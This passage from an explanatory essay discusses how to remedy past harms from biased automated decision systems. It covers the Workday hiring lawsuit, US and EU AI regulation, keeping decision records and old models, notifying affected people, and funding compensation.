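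Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software did no harm. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: 356 million applications and 27 million job offers. More than nine in ten applications therefore did not lead to an offer, and individual accounts would be mostly rejections even if the software had cut older people's chances by a third. A proper test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, which requires the missing ages.

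The order requires the plaintiffs to show that the AI did not recommend them, whereas in the kidney repair the hospitals had to search for the evidence. The difference is partly justified, since the OPTN had already accepted that its rule was wrong, while Workday disputes the accusation. But the plaintiffs have to prove what is in the records even though they have the least access to them.

If the plaintiffs win, they could get damages and a court order to change the software. The order could help any applicant whom the software unfairly disadvantaged and who plans to apply again. Damages are harder, because whether an applicant lost anything may depend on their qualifications, and someone else has long since taken the job.

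### What the law requires

In the United States, the 2024 anti-discrimination rule that affects race-based lung equations implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programs that receive federal money. Since May 2025, the rule has required these programs to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which patient care decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Both requirements apply to paper charts and simple equations as well as AI.

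The search duty concerns a tool's inputs, so it might not reveal the racial bias in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, which did not use race. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to such bias, but a complaint would have to rest on the tool's effects. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. KFF adds that the administration has reduced or removed equity requirements for AI in health care. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but not those on decision tools, which appear to remain in force. A hospital that ignores the provisions on decision tools probably runs little risk of federal action for now.

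The rule also doesn't require hospitals to review old decisions. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest that future federal rules could use civil rights law to give patients an explicit way to seek redress.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also imposes duties that could help with repairs. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits. They would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

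The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run, and the developer and the organization using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A hiring tool's log might show that the system ran on a certain day without including the application it scored. Six months is also short for a repair, which can depend on much older records, such as the twelve-year-old blood test that got Dexter Welch his waiting time back.

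Developers must monitor how their systems perform in use. If a system breaks the Act's rules, its developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but nobody has to reconsider the applicants it has already rejected. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The explanation may help them challenge the decision but doesn't reverse it.

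Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties on monitoring and explanation depend on the postponed definition of high risk, so they will probably have little effect before then. Systems already on the market are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, which gives companies a reason to leave old systems as they are. Those meant for public authorities must still comply by 2030.

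| Duty | Applies from | Effect on past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US: find and reduce discrimination in patient care tools | May 2025 | None |
| EU: keep logs for six months | December 2027 | Preserves some evidence |
| EU: monitor and correct the system | December 2027 in practice | None |
| EU: explain a decision on request | December 2027 in practice | Gives reasons, but no new decision |

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, does more for past decisions. Since 2018 it has let people contest significant decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement. But each person has to find out about the decision and object, and an employer can avoid the rule by having a recruiter make a genuine choice after seeing the system's score.

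### Keeping records

The simplest way to prepare for a repair is to save, for each decision, the facts the system used, the system's version and instructions, the result, and what a person then did with it. The institution can then run the corrected model on the saved facts and compare the new result with the original, without rerunning the old model.

Storing the records costs little. If each of the 356 million applications in 2024 took up 100 kilobytes, the total would be about 36 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Protecting and searching the records costs more. The transplant staff, for example, spent evenings looking for old blood tests.

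Privacy is a more serious objection to keeping records. Résumés, medical questions and conversations with a chatbot are sensitive, and the longer they are stored, the more time thieves and curious employees have to get at them. European law also requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need. Yet an organization that never records race or age will struggle to find the people whom a fault disadvantaged. Organizations could give those details to an outside custodian, who would release them only for an audit or a repair and delete them after a fixed period. For decisions about jobs, benefits or medical care, that period should be years, because faults can take that long to discover. But most users would probably rather have their casual chatbot conversations deleted than kept for a repair that may never happen.

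Another reason for companies to delete records is that plaintiffs can use them in court. Companies may also keep test results secret. In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data, Law360 reported. This protection may encourage companies to test their software honestly, but it leaves applicants without the results. A legal duty to keep decision records would at least stop careful companies from being at a disadvantage to those that delete everything.

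### Keeping old models

If a fault affected people whose results nobody saved, investigators may need the old model itself. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, though repairing decisions was not its reason for doing so.

Storing a model costs little compared with keeping it usable. An old version may need software and hardware that the company no longer runs, as well as the documents it consulted. Thieves can also steal stored parameters, and they could find a retired chatbot more useful than the current one because it may lack newer safeguards against misuse. This risk is serious for powerful general models but small for a program that only scores job applications. Developers could keep powerful models offline and run them only under supervision, since a repair can usually wait a few weeks.

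A company could test a model for some faults before retiring it and keep only the results. Han and colleagues estimated GPT-4's hidden race multiplier from its answers about invented patients. If the company kept a multiplier like that, a hospital could later use it to estimate which real patients the model had put on the wrong side of a cut-off. But this works only for faults that somebody thought to test for before the model was retired.

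### Telling people and paying for repair

People can't ask for a repair if they don't know an AI system was involved. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) mentions this as one possible reason there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software. New York City already requires employers to tell candidates when they use such tools, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, according to Mills. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that include the tool's name, its purpose, and the kinds of data it uses. An applicant who kept these notices could tell years later which employers had used Workday's AI.

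Applicants who get a notice with every decision will soon stop reading them. A second notice, sent after someone discovers a fault, is more useful because it can tell people what happened to them and what they can claim. The organization that holds the records should send it.

Someone also has to pay. Australia's government could find A$2.4 billion, but a small software company might go bankrupt, leaving its customers' applicants with nobody to claim from. Regulators could require developers to hold insurance or contribute to a fund. As a first estimate, the amount to set aside is

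reserve per decision = share of decisions that will need repair × average payment

If one decision in 10,000 eventually required a payment of $3,000, the developer would need 30 cents per decision. That is affordable for a mortgage application but may be too much for a tool that screens thousands of résumés for each job. The share of decisions that will require payment is also hard to predict. Car accidents happen more or less independently, so an insurer can rely on averages, but a single fault in a widely used model can affect every customer at once. A fund that covered a typical year could therefore run out the first time a major fault was discovered, and the government would have to decide in advance whether to pay the rest.
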